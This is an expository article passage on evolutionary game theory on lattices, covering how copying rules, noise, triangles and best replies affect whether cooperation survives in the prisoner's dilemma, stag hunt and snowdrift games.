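Over many updates, small clusters of defectors wander about the lattice at random and can merge when they meet. A lone defector can also copy a cooperator by mistake. With T = 1.2 and K = 0.5, it does so 17% of the time when its turn comes, but with K = 0.1 only about three times in 10,000. Clusters sometimes split too, but if they split less often than they merge and die out, defectors disappear. Under Nowak and May's deterministic rule, isolated clusters stay where they are, so a few defectors remain forever.

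Chance therefore helps cooperators when T is low but harms them when T is high, and the harm is clearest on the eight-neighbour lattice. Szabó and Tőke repeated their simulations there, again with the extra round, and found that cooperators died out before T reached 1.4 at each of the three noise levels they tried (0.02, 0.1 and 0.5). With the same payoffs, simultaneous copy-the-best sustains cooperation up to T = 2. Szabó and Fáth made a similar comparison without the extra round, at K = 0.03, and also attribute the loss to the fronts becoming irregular, which favours defectors.

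At low noise, the graph of cooperation against T keeps some of the deterministic model's steps. With four neighbours and K = 0.1, cooperation drops visibly near T = 4/3 and T = 3/2. As K rises, the steps smooth out into a curve, because a small change in T that reverses the order of two payoffs then changes the odds of copying only slightly.

### How a strategy dies out

Close to the upper threshold, cooperators survive only in scattered clusters among defectors. The clusters drift, change shape, split, merge and sometimes vanish. As T rises further, the long-run share of cooperators shrinks smoothly to zero, which physicists call a continuous transition. Under copy-the-best, by contrast, cooperation jumps from one level to another at fixed values of T.

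The share falls in a particular way. If T₂ is the upper threshold, then just below it

$$\text{share of cooperators} \propto (T_2 - T)^{\beta},$$

and Szabó and Tőke's simulations gave β = 0.56 for K = 0.1 and 0.59 for K = 0.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.03. An exponent of about 0.58 means that halving the distance to the threshold cuts the share of cooperators by a third.

That number was already known from directed percolation, a model of water trickling down through porous rock in which each channel between two pores is open with some fixed probability. Some water gets through to any depth if this probability is above a critical value, and otherwise every trickle ends somewhere. If depth stands for time and a wet pore for a cooperator, clusters of cooperators behave like the trickles. A trickle can branch, join another or dry up, but dry rock never becomes wet by itself, just as no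 copying rule can bring back a strategy that has died out. Physicists call a state that the lattice cannot leave, such as all defectors, absorbing. An epidemic has the same structure if the disease passes only between neighbours and never arises spontaneously.

Peter Grassberger and Hans-Karl Janssen conjectured in the early 1980s that nearly all models of this kind have the same exponents, provided that interactions are short-ranged and there is no special symmetry. If so, the payoffs and the rule affect where the threshold lies but not the exponent. The lattice game is unusual in having two absorbing states, all defectors and all cooperators, with a transition into each. Near the lower threshold, the wandering gangs of defectors correspond to the trickles. Szabó and Tőke measured an exponent of 0.62 ± 0.05 there at K = 0.5. At K = 0.1 they saw no clear power law at that end, which they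 attributed to the rates of wandering and dying changing very steeply with T when noise is low.

Villegas and Meloni (2026) made a much larger test in *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas*. They used a triangular lattice, on which each player has six neighbours, with up to 4,096 sites a side, and varied S while holding T at 1.1. They started some 460 million runs with a single cooperator among defectors. At the threshold value of S, the probability that any cooperators were left after a time t fell as t to the power −0.44 ± 0.01, compared with −0.4505 for directed percolation. When they replaced the two-player game with a three-player game on each small triangle, the threshold moved from S = 0.0375 to S = 0.262, but the exponents agreed within the margin of error.

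Thresholds take a lot of computing time to measure because the random swings grow and the lattice settles more slowly as T approaches the threshold. With the exponents that Szabó and Fáth quote, halving the distance to the threshold multiplies the settling time by about 2.5. They estimated in their 2007 review that getting a reliable figure for a population with 1% cooperators could take several weeks on a personal computer.

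### Without the round against oneself

The thresholds of 1.66 and 1.85 depend heavily on the extra round, because it gives every cooperator one more point, which is a lot when each player has only four neighbours. Izquierdo and colleagues quote Timothy Killingback and Michael Doebeli, who considered including this round biologically natural if each site holds a whole population using one strategy, but unnatural if it holds a single individual.

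Without the extra round, the range in which cooperators survive on the four-neighbour lattice nearly disappears. Szabó and Fáth report that at K = 0.4 the two strategies coexist from T = 0.9520 to T = 1.0728. The lower threshold now lies outside the prisoner's dilemma, so defectors never die out in that game. Cooperators survive only if cheating a cooperator earns a payoff at most about 7% higher than cooperating with one.

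*Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices* (Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki, 2005) maps how the upper threshold of T varies with the noise K, on lattices of 400 to 2,000 sites a side. The threshold is highest near K = 0.32 and falls to 1 both as K goes to zero and as K becomes very large. Cooperators therefore need a moderate amount of noise when T is only slightly above 1. At T = 1.03, they survive only if K is between 0.084 and 1.151.

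The decline at high noise occurs because copying becomes a coin toss and earning more stops mattering. The decline at low noise is harder to explain, because players then judge payoffs more accurately. The payoffs on a ragged edge may explain it. A defector in a notch one site wide, with cooperators on three sides, earns 3T, while the cooperator at the bottom of the notch touches three other cooperators and earns 3. The defector is ahead whenever T is above 1, by 0.09 points if T = 1.03. At that same T, a cooperator on a flat stretch of the border earns 3 and the defector facing it earns 1.03, so the cooperator leads by almost 2.

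With K = 0.32, a lead of 2 is still close to decisive, but a lead of 0.09 hardly matters. If the defector in the notch picks the cooperator below it, it copies that cooperator 43% of the time, whereas with K = 0.01 it almost never does. Because the cooperators' leads are large and the defectors' are small, moderate noise mainly removes the defectors' advantage. With the extra round, the cooperator at the bottom of the notch earns 4 instead of 3, so it is ahead of the defector as long as T is below 4/3.

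The pair approximation, a common shortcut in this literature, estimates how strategies spread by tracking only the probabilities for two neighbouring sites. It fails badly on the four-neighbour lattice, giving a threshold of 2 as K goes to zero, where simulations give 1. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki got the correct limit once they tracked blocks of 2 by 2 sites or more. At K = 0.4, blocks of 3 by 3 give a threshold of 1.066, close to the simulated 1.073.

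### Triangles and the limit of no noise

Other lattices respond to low noise in the opposite way. The kagome lattice is made of triangles that touch at their corners, and each player has four neighbours, as on the square lattice. Szabó and colleagues found that its threshold is 3/2 at K = 0 and falls steadily as noise increases.

Szabó and Fáth explain the difference by following one triangle of cooperators surrounded by defectors. Each of the three earns 2, and each defector next to them earns T. The player at one corner also belongs to a second triangle, whose other two members defect. Suppose one of these defectors copies the corner player. The newcomer earns only 1, and the remaining defector touches two cooperators and earns 2T, so the newcomer may soon switch back. But the corner player now has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3. If 2T is below 3, the remaining defector may copy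 the corner player first, completing the second triangle. Its members each earn at least 2, while the defectors outside earn T, so the cooperators are safe as long as nobody makes a mistake. From there cooperation can spread to the next triangle. It stops where two growing branches meet at the same defector, who earns from both, so defectors also survive.

*Phase diagrams* also reports early results for the eight-neighbour and triangular lattices, where the threshold likewise stays above 1 as noise disappears. *Effects of strategy-migration direction and noise in the evolutionary spatial prisoner's dilemma* (2009) reports that, at K = 0.01, cooperators vanish at about T = 1.5 on the kagome lattice and about T = 1.2 on the eight-neighbour lattice. On the kagome lattice, many of the surviving cooperators are in isolated groups of five, each formed by two triangles that share a corner. When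 these groups are packed as closely as possible without disturbing one another, cooperators make up a quarter of the population, and the simulations came close to that share.

A high clustering coefficient is not enough to keep cooperators alive at low noise. Szabó and colleagues also tried a lattice built of groups of four players, all linked to one another, with a single link from each player to a different group. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, against 1/3 for the kagome lattice, yet cooperators die out at low noise almost exactly as they do on the plain four-neighbour lattice, which has no triangles. The triangles within a group overlap, but only single links connect one group to the next, so a completed triangle has no triangle outside its group to spread into. Szabó and colleagues conjectured that cooperation survives as noise falls to zero only where overlapping triangles extend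 across the whole network. A line on which players also interact with their second neighbours seems to be an exception, since it has such triangles but the threshold still seems to fall to 1.

These diagrams all set S at zero or just below it, which is the easiest version of the prisoner's dilemma for cooperators. The threshold that Villegas and Meloni measured can serve as a check on a harder case. On their triangular lattice, with T = 1.1, K = 1 and payoffs added up over six neighbours, cooperators survive only if S is above 0.03754. A positive S makes the game a snowdrift game, so at this noise level cooperators on the lattice die out in every prisoner's dilemma with T = 1.1, despite its triangles. When S is between zero and the threshold, cooperators do worse with fixed neighbours than in a well-mixed population. At S = 0.03, for example, they settle at about 23% of a well-mixed population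 but die out on the lattice.

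## The stag hunt among players who copy their neighbours

In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector in a field of cooperators earns more than anyone near it, so a single defector can always start to invade. In the stag hunt, T is below 1. On the eight-neighbour lattice, a lone defector earns 8T, less than the 8 that a cooperator earns when all its neighbours cooperate. A lone cooperator among defectors earns 8S, which is a loss. Each strategy is therefore fairly secure where it is already common, and the outcome depends on how the border between their territories moves.

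In a well-mixed population, the game with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65 needs more than 65% of players to cooperate at the start for cooperation to spread, so a population that starts with half cooperating ends in defection. Roca and colleagues started the same game with half the players cooperating on an eight-neighbour lattice under the replicator rule, and everybody ended up cooperating.

Most of the explanation lies in what the players earn from their eight games:

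| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator earns | −5.20 | −3.55 | −1.90 | −0.25 | 1.40 | 3.05 | 4.70 | 6.35 | 8.00 |
| Defector earns | 0 | 0.65 | 1.30 | 1.95 | 2.60 | 3.25 | 3.90 | 4.55 | 5.20 |

If a cooperator and a defector have the same number of cooperating neighbours, the cooperator earns more only when that number is six or higher. This follows from the well-mixed threshold of 65%, since 65% of eight neighbours is 5.2.

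### Patches in a random start

When a random half of the players start as cooperators, players have four cooperating neighbours on average, but about 14% have six or more. Roca and colleagues base their explanation on this variation. Some patches start above the threshold even though the population as a whole does not. Cooperators in those patches earn more, and nearby defectors copy them. In their snapshots, cooperators with few cooperating neighbours vanish during the first steps. The rest form compact clusters, which spread until they fill the lattice.

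As it stands, the argument would apply equally well to defectors. At the start of the example, players with fewer than six cooperating neighbours outnumber the others by about six to one, and defection earns them a higher payoff. The few patches with many cooperators can win only if the border between cooperators and defectors tends to move in the cooperators' favour.

### Why the border moves

Along a straight border, a cooperator has five cooperating neighbours and earns 3.05, while the defector facing it has three and earns 1.95. Under copy-the-best, the border therefore advances. The condition for this at other payoffs, 5 + 3S > 3T, is the same as

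$$T - S < \frac{5}{3}.$$

The corresponding condition for a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors is 1 + S > T, or T − S < 1, so the lattice raises the limit on T − S from 1 to 5/3. Among all stag hunts with S between −1 and 0 and T between 0 and 1, cooperators win in half of the games in the well-mixed population, and their straight borders advance in 94% of them on the lattice. Among prisoner's dilemmas with S in the same range and T between 1 and 2, the share rises from none to 22%.

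The limit rises because cooperators and defectors at a border have different neighbours. In a well-mixed population, both face the same mixture of opponents. At a border, copying compares a cooperator whose neighbours mostly cooperate with a defector whose neighbours mostly defect. A player who copies never works out what cooperation would earn in its own position. Under best reply, players would do so, and the border in this game would move the other way, because 62.5% of a border cooperator's neighbours cooperate, which is less than the 65% needed to make stag the better choice.

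Stray cooperators also do less harm in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. In the prisoner's dilemma, two strays beside a 3×3 block of cooperators could raise a neighbouring defector's earnings above those of the block's centre, and most blocks broke up. In a stag hunt, even a defector with eight cooperating neighbours earns less than the 8 that the centre earns. Under copy-the-best, the rim of the block therefore always copies the centre, and no arrangement of strays can break the block.

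A random half-and-half start on 10,000 sites nearly always contains 3×3 blocks of cooperators, and one that grows is enough for cooperators to take over. Roca and colleagues note that with eight neighbours a 2×3 block can be enough. In the example game, its two middle members earn 3.05 each and convert the rows on either side, provided no strays interfere. These smaller blocks matter when cooperators are scarce. If only a third of the players cooperate at the start, a lattice of this size contains an average of only 0.5 complete 3×3 blocks, but about 27 blocks of 2×3. Roca and colleagues also ran the example from that start under copy-the-best, and cooperators still took over, much faster than under the replicator rule.

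Physicists use the term "critical nucleus" for a patch that is just large enough to grow. In the models of *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games* (2014), a population with two stable outcomes can switch from one to the other through such a nucleus if the players stand in a line longer than a certain length, but not if they are well mixed.

### Converts need company

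Under the replicator rule, the border moves slowly and does not stay straight. In the example game, a defector in the border row picks one of the three cooperators facing it with probability 3/8. It then copies that cooperator with a probability equal to the payoff difference, 1.10, divided by the largest possible difference, 13.2. Its chance of switching is therefore about 3% per step.

A player who switches to cooperation alone has three cooperators behind it and five defectors around it, so it earns −0.25 and switches back with a probability of about 8% per step. But its switch raises the earnings of the three cooperators behind it from 3.05 to 4.70. The two defectors beside it now have higher-earning cooperators to copy, and the chance that at least one of them does so is about 9% per step. A lone cooperator is therefore slightly more likely to be joined by a neighbour than to switch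 back.

Two adjacent converts are much safer, because each has four cooperating neighbours and earns 1.40. In each step, the chance that either switches back is about 2%, while the chance that a third player joins them is about 12%.

These numbers depend on the triangles in the lattice. Two players who share a side have four neighbours in common, and two who touch at a corner have two. A defector who copies a member of a cluster is therefore likely to have other members next to it already. According to Roca and colleagues, this is how a patch that happened to start with many cooperators passes on its advantage, because each convert also has many cooperating neighbours, and its own neighbours can then copy it.

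A large random network has almost no triangles, so a player that has just switched to cooperating can be sure of only one cooperating neighbour, the one it copied. If only that one of its eight neighbours cooperated, it would earn −3.55 in the example game and would probably soon switch back.

### 1,681 games and several rules

To find out how far such results generalise, Roca and colleagues varied S from −1 to 1 and T from 0 to 2 in increments of 0.05. The resulting grid of 41 by 41 games includes stag hunts, prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and harmless games in which cooperation is always the better choice. They ran each game 100 times with 10,000 players, for 10,000 time steps per run. If neither strategy had taken over by then, they averaged the share of cooperators over the last tenth of the run.

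The scan was repeated on lattices with four, six and eight neighbours, and on random networks where everyone has the same number of neighbours as on the matching lattice. Unlike players in a well-mixed population, players on a lattice have only a few, fixed neighbours, and on some lattices those neighbours are also neighbours of each other. The random networks are an important control because a comparison with the well-mixed population alone cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

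Besides copy-the-best and the replicator rule, they tried two more copying rules. Under the multiple replicator rule, a player checks all its neighbours instead of one, so it switches more often. Under the Moran rule, it picks from among its neighbours and itself with probabilities proportional to earnings, so it sometimes copies a player who did worse. They also ran noisy copying at three noise levels. Compared with a well-mixed population that starts half and half, the eight-neighbour lattice had these effects:

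| Copying rule | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Replicator | Large gain in cooperation | Almost no change |
| Multiple replicator | Large gain | Almost no change |
| Moran | Small gain | Almost no change |
| Copy-the-best | Nearly full cooperation | Large gain |
| Noisy, K = 0.1 | Large gain | Almost no change |
| Noisy, K = 10 | Small gain | Almost no change |

The stag hunt gain appears under every copying rule, although its size varies a lot. The prisoner's dilemma gain is large only under copy-the-best, the rule that Nowak and May used.

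There is almost no change across the square of prisoner's dilemmas as a whole, but cooperators do survive in a small region of it. Fu, Nowak and Hauert (2010), in *Invasion and expansion of cooperators in lattice populations*, placed a small square of cooperators among defectors on an eight-neighbour lattice. Players updated one at a time, copying a random neighbour with a probability proportional to how far that neighbour's payoff exceeded their own. In their game, a cooperator bears a cost to give its partner a benefit, and cooperators spread only if the cost was below about 15% of the benefit. On the usual scale, that limit is roughly T = 1.18 and S = −0.18. Near that limit, a cluster needed about 60 members to survive.

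Roca and colleagues also started the game with a third, a half or two thirds of the players cooperating. Under copy-the-best, the line separating full cooperation from full defection stayed in the same place for all three, because one cluster of cooperators that can grow is enough to decide the result, and nearly every start contains one. Under the replicator rule, the line moved with the starting share of cooperators, as it does in a well-mixed population, but from all three starts cooperators won in more stag hunts on the lattice than in a well-mixed population.

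Updating the players one at a time made little difference to the stag hunt under either rule. With copy-the-best, the only important changes were in a corner of the snowdrift games, where S is below about 0.3 and T is above 5/3. According to Roca and colleagues, this corner includes Huberman and Glance's game, in which cooperation vanished when players did not update simultaneously.

### How much of the gain comes from triangles

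With four neighbours, the lattice and the random network gave similar results under the replicator rule. Under copy-the-best, the boundaries between the different outcomes were even in the same places. With six or eight neighbours, the lattices produced much more cooperation than the random networks. The four-neighbour lattice is the only one of the three without triangles, and the six-neighbour lattice has a clustering coefficient of 0.4, almost as high as that of the eight-neighbour lattice. Roca and colleagues therefore concluded that a lattice matters chiefly when it has triangles.

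Under the replicator rule, the influence of the lattice grew as the number of neighbours rose, while the small influence of the random network faded, presumably because a larger sample of neighbours is closer to the population average. Segovia-Martin's results for the prisoner's dilemma under copy-the-best fit the same pattern, with cooperation lasting to a much higher T on the eight-neighbour lattice than on the matching random network.

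Two earlier groups of studies may contradict each other for the same reason. Michael Cohen, Rick Riolo and Robert Axelrod found that random networks supported cooperation as well as lattices did, and concluded that fixed partners were what mattered. Margarita Ifti and colleagues, and later Marco Tomassini and colleagues, found that triangles were important. Cohen's group used four neighbours, so their lattice had no triangles, while the other two groups used eight.

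A lattice without triangles may still help cooperators. Roca and colleagues saw a slightly stronger effect on the four-neighbour lattice than on the random network. Szolnoki and Perc (2019), in *Seasonal payoff variations and the evolution of cooperation in social dilemmas*, found a clearer difference between networks with four neighbours per player. The payoffs in their simulations alternated between a dilemma and an easy game (T = 0.9, S = 0.1) in which cooperating is always the better choice. Cooperators took over in more of the stag hunts on the lattice than on the random network. In Szolnoki and Perc's explanation, cooperators advance best along smooth borders, but a random network does not allow compact clusters with such borders, and its long-range links help defectors get into cooperative territory.

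The simulations also include a stag hunt that cooperators lose on the lattice. With T = 0.92 and S = −0.5, cooperation spreads in a well-mixed population only if more than 86% of players cooperate. On a straight border of the four-neighbour lattice, a cooperator earns 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 and the defector facing it earns 0.92, so cooperators should advance easily. Yet when the simulations switched between this game and an easier one, a strip of cooperators shrank, because defectors gained more ground during this game than cooperators regained during the easier one. When copying involves chance, the border becomes ragged, and the payoffs on a straight border no longer reliably predict which way it will move.

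Triangles also have to connect with one another. Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki studied a network of tightly linked groups that has many triangles but behaves like the plain four-neighbour lattice. Roca and colleagues accept this network as an exception in their review, and they limit their claim to networks that look the same from every site, as lattices do.

### When payoffs matter less

Noisy copying lets the researcher adjust how strongly earnings affect a player's choice. Biologists call this the strength of selection, and weak selection means that earnings matter little. On the straight border of the example game, a border cooperator earns 1.10 more than a defector who compares itself with that cooperator. The defector copies the cooperator with near certainty when K = 0.1, with a probability of 75% when K = 1, and with a probability of 53% when K = 10.

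Roca and colleagues found that the lattice had less influence as K rose through these values. They attribute this to strategies drifting from site to site almost regardless of earnings when K is high. A cluster may earn well, but the benefit disperses before it can affect the neighbourhood that produced it, and compact clusters do not form.

A formula by Hisashi Ohtsuki and Martin Nowak gives the limiting case for large random networks. When earnings have only a tiny effect on copying, a population in which everyone has k neighbours behaves like a well-mixed one that plays a slightly different game, with S + Δ in place of S and T − Δ in place of T. If each player compares itself with one neighbour, as in noisy copying, then

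$$\Delta = \frac{1 - (T - S)}{k - 2}.$$

In the example game, T − S is 1.3, so with eight neighbours Δ is −0.05. The game becomes T = 0.70 and S = −0.70, and the threshold rises from 0.65 to 0.70, so the network makes cooperation slightly harder. More generally, Δ is positive when T − S is below 1 and negative when it is above 1. In a well-mixed population that starts with equal numbers of cooperators and defectors, cooperators also win when T − S is below 1 and lose when it is above 1. A network of this kind therefore strengthens the strategy that would already win from that start and cannot change the winner.

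Other copying rules favour cooperators more. If players choose whom to copy from among their neighbours and themselves, in proportion to earnings, Ohtsuki and Nowak's formula gives a Δ of about 0.14 for the example game, and the threshold falls to 0.51. A population that starts with half cooperators would still end in defection, because it starts just below that threshold.

### The dispute over Hauert's survey

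Hauert (2002), in *Effects of space in 2×2 games*, had already surveyed a much wider range of games, varying S and T from −5 to 5 in steps of 0.2 on lattices of 51 by 51 sites with four or eight neighbours. Either 20% or 80% of the players cooperated at the start. He let each run settle for 24 generations, averaged the share of cooperators over the next 24, and repeated this ten times. His players used copy-the-best, a rule like the multiple replicator rule, or a rule like the Moran rule.

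Hauert proposed as a rule of thumb that what happens to a single 3×3 block among opponents roughly predicts what happens to the whole lattice. With eight neighbours, the edges of a cooperating block grow if T < S + 5/3, the same condition as for a straight border. With four neighbours, the corners of a block grow if T < 2 + 2S. Roca and colleagues confirmed the rule of thumb for copy-the-best with eight neighbours, but found that it fails under the replicator rule, where the starting mix also matters.

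They nevertheless called Hauert's survey inconclusive. In their own simulations, populations of this size needed well over 1,000 steps to settle when copying involved chance, but Hauert had run his for only 48 in total. He had also compared lattices only with well-mixed populations, so he could not isolate the effect of triangles.

Hauert deliberately kept his runs short. A strategy needs at least 25 generations to spread across a lattice of 51 by 51 sites, so he reasoned that after 24 the lattice's limited size could not yet have affected the outcome. Roca and colleagues disagreed, because near the line between full cooperation and full defection, clusters may take a long time to fill the lattice, and the result is not final until they have. They argued that measuring the effect of size requires larger lattices.

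The objection matters most for Hauert's claim about the stag hunt. He reported that when copying involves chance, space levels out differences in the starting mix. Compared with a well-mixed population, cooperators won in more games from a 20% start and in fewer from an 80% start. Unfinished runs could produce the same pattern, since the losing strategy has not had time to die out, and Hauert warned that his method tended to overestimate the rarer strategy. Roca and colleagues found a gain for cooperators from all of their starts, but their highest start was two thirds cooperators, so they did not test whether cooperators lose ground from 80%. Cooperators might do so in a game with a threshold just below 0.8, where a well-mixed population would end up cooperating from that start, but a patch on a lattice that happened to be short of cooperators could grow.

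The two surveys also differ in resolution. Strictly inside the stag-hunt square, where S is between −1 and 0 and T is between 0 and 1, Hauert's grid has only 16 games and Roca and colleagues' grid has 361.

Hauert disagrees less with Roca and colleagues about robustness than it seems. He wrote that his conclusions were almost independent of the update rule of the lattice, meaning whether players update together or one at a time. The review by Roca and colleagues leaves out the words "of the lattice" and so attributes to him a claim he did not make. He found that the more chance there is in the rule players use to copy, the closer the results come to those of a well-mixed population. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators could hardly persist under the rule with the most chance, and the longer runs by Roca and colleagues largely support his findings on that game.

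### The snowdrift game

Clustering can work against cooperators in the snowdrift game, where the best choice is the opposite of the other player's. In 2004 Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported that a lattice can reduce or even eliminate cooperation in this game. They set T = 1 + r and S = 1 − r, so that a well-mixed population settles with a share 1 − r of cooperators. On an eight-neighbour lattice under the replicator rule, cooperators did better than this when r was small and worse when it was medium or large. Fu and colleagues found that they died out at about r = 0.78, although 22% of a well-mixed population would still cooperate. At that point a lone cooperator's earnings, 8(1 − r), fall below the 1 + r that each defector around it earns. Cooperators form thin, branching clusters in this game, because a defector beside a compact cluster earns so much that its neighbours copy it. Roca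 and colleagues add that defection starts to earn more once cooperators make up a share 1 − r of a player's own neighbourhood, which happens among clustered cooperators while their share of the whole population is still lower. According to the review, a lattice raises cooperation up to about T = 1.7 under copy-the-best but only up to about 1.15 under the replicator rule, which explains why Killingback and Doebeli had reported a gain in 1996. EvoLudo describes the contrast between the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game as very robust, but the changes it lists are to the timing of updates and the shape of the lattice, not to the copying rule.

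## The stag hunt among players who choose a best reply

In the stag hunt with T = 0.65 and S = −0.65, players who copy successful neighbours all end up hunting stag on the eight-neighbour lattice, whereas players who choose a best reply end up hunting hare. A best reply depends on what a player's neighbours are doing now, not on what they earned.

On a straight border, a stag hunter has five neighbours who hunt stag and three who hunt hare. It earns 3.05 and would earn 5 × 0.65 = 3.25 by hunting hare, so it switches. A hare hunter on the border has three stag-hunting neighbours. It earns 1.95 and would earn −0.25 by hunting stag, so it stays with hare. Hare hunting therefore spreads row by row, even though a stag hunter surrounded by stag hunters earns 8 and a hare hunter surrounded by hare hunters earns nothing.

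### Risk dominance

Against a partner who is equally likely to play either strategy, stag earns (1 + S)/2 on average and hare earns T/2. Hare is therefore the better choice, or risk-dominant, when T − S is above 1, and in the example it is 1.3. In the version in Skyrms (2001), *The Stag Hunt*, a hare is always worth 3, a shared stag is worth 4 and hunting stag alone yields nothing. A player who thinks the partner is equally likely to hunt stag or hare expects 2 from stag and 3 from hare, and so hunts hare, although both players would prefer to share a stag.

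Best replies depend only on what a player loses by failing to match its partner. In the example, a player loses 1 − T = 0.35 by hunting hare beside a stag hunter and 0.65 by hunting stag beside a hare hunter. The payoffs of the two stable outcomes do not matter in themselves. If every player received ten extra points for each neighbour who hunts stag, all-stag would become a far better outcome, but nobody's best reply would change.

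### Counting neighbours across the border

In the example, stag is a best reply for a player if at least 65% of its neighbours hunt stag, and hare is a best reply if at least 35% hunt hare. A player next to a straight border has one of its four neighbours (25%) on the other side, or three of its eight (37.5%) on the eight-neighbour lattice. A strategy advances along the border if that share is enough to make it a best reply. Hare therefore advances with eight neighbours and stops with four.

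On the eight-neighbour lattice, a 3×3 block of hare hunters is enough to convert any number of stag hunters. The player opposite the middle of each side touches three hare hunters, so it switches. The players beside it then touch three as well and switch, followed by those diagonal to the corners, and the block grows to 5×5. No member switches back, because even a corner member has three hare-hunting neighbours. Under copy-the-best, the same block disappears in two steps.

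Morris (2000), in *Contagion*, studied this kind of spread on networks in general. He asked when a strategy that starts with a finite group can reach everybody in an infinite population of best-replying players. The contagion threshold, the largest critical share of neighbours at which this can happen, is 1/4 on the square lattice with four neighbours and 3/8 on the one with eight. It can't be higher, because outside any finite group there is an untouched half-plane in which every player has at least 3/4 (or 5/8) of its neighbours. The threshold is 1/2 on a line where each player has two neighbours, and on a square lattice it approaches 1/2 as neighbourhoods get wider.

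Morris also proved that no network has a threshold above 1/2. Suppose that players adopt a strategy only when more than half of their neighbours use it, and call a link between an adopter and a non-adopter mixed. Each new adopter has more links to adopters than to non-adopters, so its switch removes more mixed links than it creates. The number of mixed links starts finite and falls with every adoption, so the spread must stop. In the example, hunting stag is a best reply only if at least 65% of a player's neighbours hunt stag, so a few stag hunters cannot convert a large population of best-replying players on any network.

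### Kinks in the border

If each strategy needs more than 3/8 of a player's neighbours, neither can advance across a straight border on the eight-neighbour lattice. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009) found in *Promotion of cooperation on networks?* that such a border can still move where it has a kink, a step one site deep. The stag hunter and the hare hunter at the step each have four neighbours of each kind, so the risk-dominant strategy advances there. On the four-neighbour lattice, players at a kink have two neighbours of each kind, as do those all along a diagonal border.

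In the simulations, each player revised its strategy with a probability of 0.1 per step. When half the players started as cooperators, the outcome was practically the same in a well-mixed population as on lattices, random networks and networks with a few highly connected players. In the stag hunt, the risk-dominant strategy won.

The lattice mattered when the two strategies started in unequal numbers. With a third of the players hunting stag at first, stag won in about twice as many stag hunts on the four-neighbour lattice as in a well-mixed population. With two thirds hunting stag at first, hare gained by the same amount. Lattices of best-replying players thus favour whichever strategy is risk-dominant and weaken the influence of the starting mix, whereas lattices of copying players favoured stag from every starting mix the group tried.

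In the example game, hare gains from an uneven start. A well-mixed population with two thirds stag hunters would end up hunting stag. On a lattice where each player has eight neighbours and the same share of stag hunters is placed at random, about 53% of players have at least three hare-hunting neighbours. Hare is the best reply for these players, so its share rises from a third to about a half after everyone has revised once.

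With eight neighbours and an uneven start, some runs stalled with both strategies present, because all the remaining borders were straight or diagonal. These runs became very rare as Roca and colleagues enlarged the lattice.

### Occasional mistakes

A block of hare hunters on the four-neighbour lattice cannot grow by best replies alone in the example game. But Lee and Valentinyi (2000), in *Noisy Contagion Without Mutation*, proved that the risk-dominant strategy almost surely takes over a sufficiently large two-dimensional lattice from a random start, even if players make no mistakes. This is probably because a large lattice contains a few blocks big enough to keep meeting other hare hunters as they grow. A player who touches both the block and another hare hunter has two hare-hunting neighbours out of four and switches to hare.

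Lawrence Blume had obtained the risk-dominant outcome in 1993 in a model whose players sometimes err. In this model, which Weidenholzer (2010) describes in *Coordination Games and Local Interactions*, each player revises at random moments and chooses each strategy with probability proportional to exp(U/K), where U is what the strategy would earn against the player's current neighbours. Mistakes that lose little payoff are therefore more common than mistakes that lose a lot.

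One can find the long-run result by scoring each pair of neighbours 1 − T if both hunt stag, −S if both hunt hare, and 0 if they differ. When a player switches, its own earnings change by the same amount as the total score, so in the long run the probability of any arrangement is proportional to exp(total score/K). In the example, a pair of hare hunters scores 0.65 and a pair of stag hunters 0.35. A four-neighbour lattice of 10,000 players has 20,000 pairs, so it scores 13,000 if everybody hunts hare and 7,000 if everybody hunts stag. When K is small, nearly everybody hunts hare nearly all the time.

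In a 1995 sequel, Blume removed the mistakes and let players revise in random order. The population still tended strongly to settle on the risk-dominant strategy.

Well-mixed populations with occasional mistakes also end up mostly hunting hare, but this can take extremely long. Suppose that 100 players all meet one another, everyone hunts stag, and each errs with a probability of 1% per period. Hare becomes the better choice for the rest only when at least 35 players hunt it, and the chance that so many err in the same period is below 1 in 10⁴³. Switching back to stag requires at least 65 mistakes, so the population mostly hunts hare in the very long run, but no real population would last long enough for this to happen.

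Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, showed that small neighbourhoods remove this delay. He placed the players on a circle, where each meets only the nearest few on either side. If each has two neighbours, hunting hare is a best reply whenever at least one of them does. Two adjacent hare hunters never switch back, and hare spreads from them in both directions, so a circle of 100 is all hare within about 50 rounds. A single mistake can start this if a neighbour switches to hare before the player who erred returns to stag. Ellison concluded that history largely determines what people do in a large well-mixed population, but that the risk-dominant outcome can arrive soon enough to matter among players with few neighbours.

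According to Weidenholzer, if mistakes have a small probability ε and each player meets k others on each side, the waiting time on the circle is of order (1/ε)^k, whatever the size of the population. In a well-mixed population, the exponent grows in proportion to the population's size.

The shift to hare hunting is also fast on the four-neighbour lattice, as Ellison showed in later work. Two mistakes at diagonally adjacent sites convert the two players between them, which makes a 2×2 block in which everyone has two hare-hunting neighbours. After that, one mistake next to the block's edge can convert the whole row. The waiting time is of order 1/ε², again regardless of the number of players.

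The prediction for well-mixed populations also depends on mistakes being equally likely whatever everybody is doing. If players err much more often when all hunt hare than when all hunt stag, perhaps because they are dissatisfied, stag can become the long-run outcome. This matters less on a large circle, because a few mistakes are still enough to start hare spreading, while undoing it takes mistakes all around the circle.

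### Skyrms on location

The philosopher Brian Skyrms treats the stag hunt as a model of the social contract, with hare hunting as the state of nature. In *Stag Hunt with Neighbors*, a chapter of *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, Skyrms (2003) calls Ellison's result the bad news about location, because playing with neighbours does not help people out of hare hunting, and a group that hunts stag can stop doing so very quickly. The good news in the chapter comes from a lattice on which players copy their most successful neighbour.

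Going from the circle to that lattice changes the network and the rule at once. Counting payoffs along a straight border in the example game separates the two:

| Network | Copy-the-best | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, two neighbours | Border stays put | Hare advances |
| Four-neighbour lattice | Stag advances | Border stays put until someone errs, then hare advances |
| Eight-neighbour lattice | Stag advances | Hare advances |

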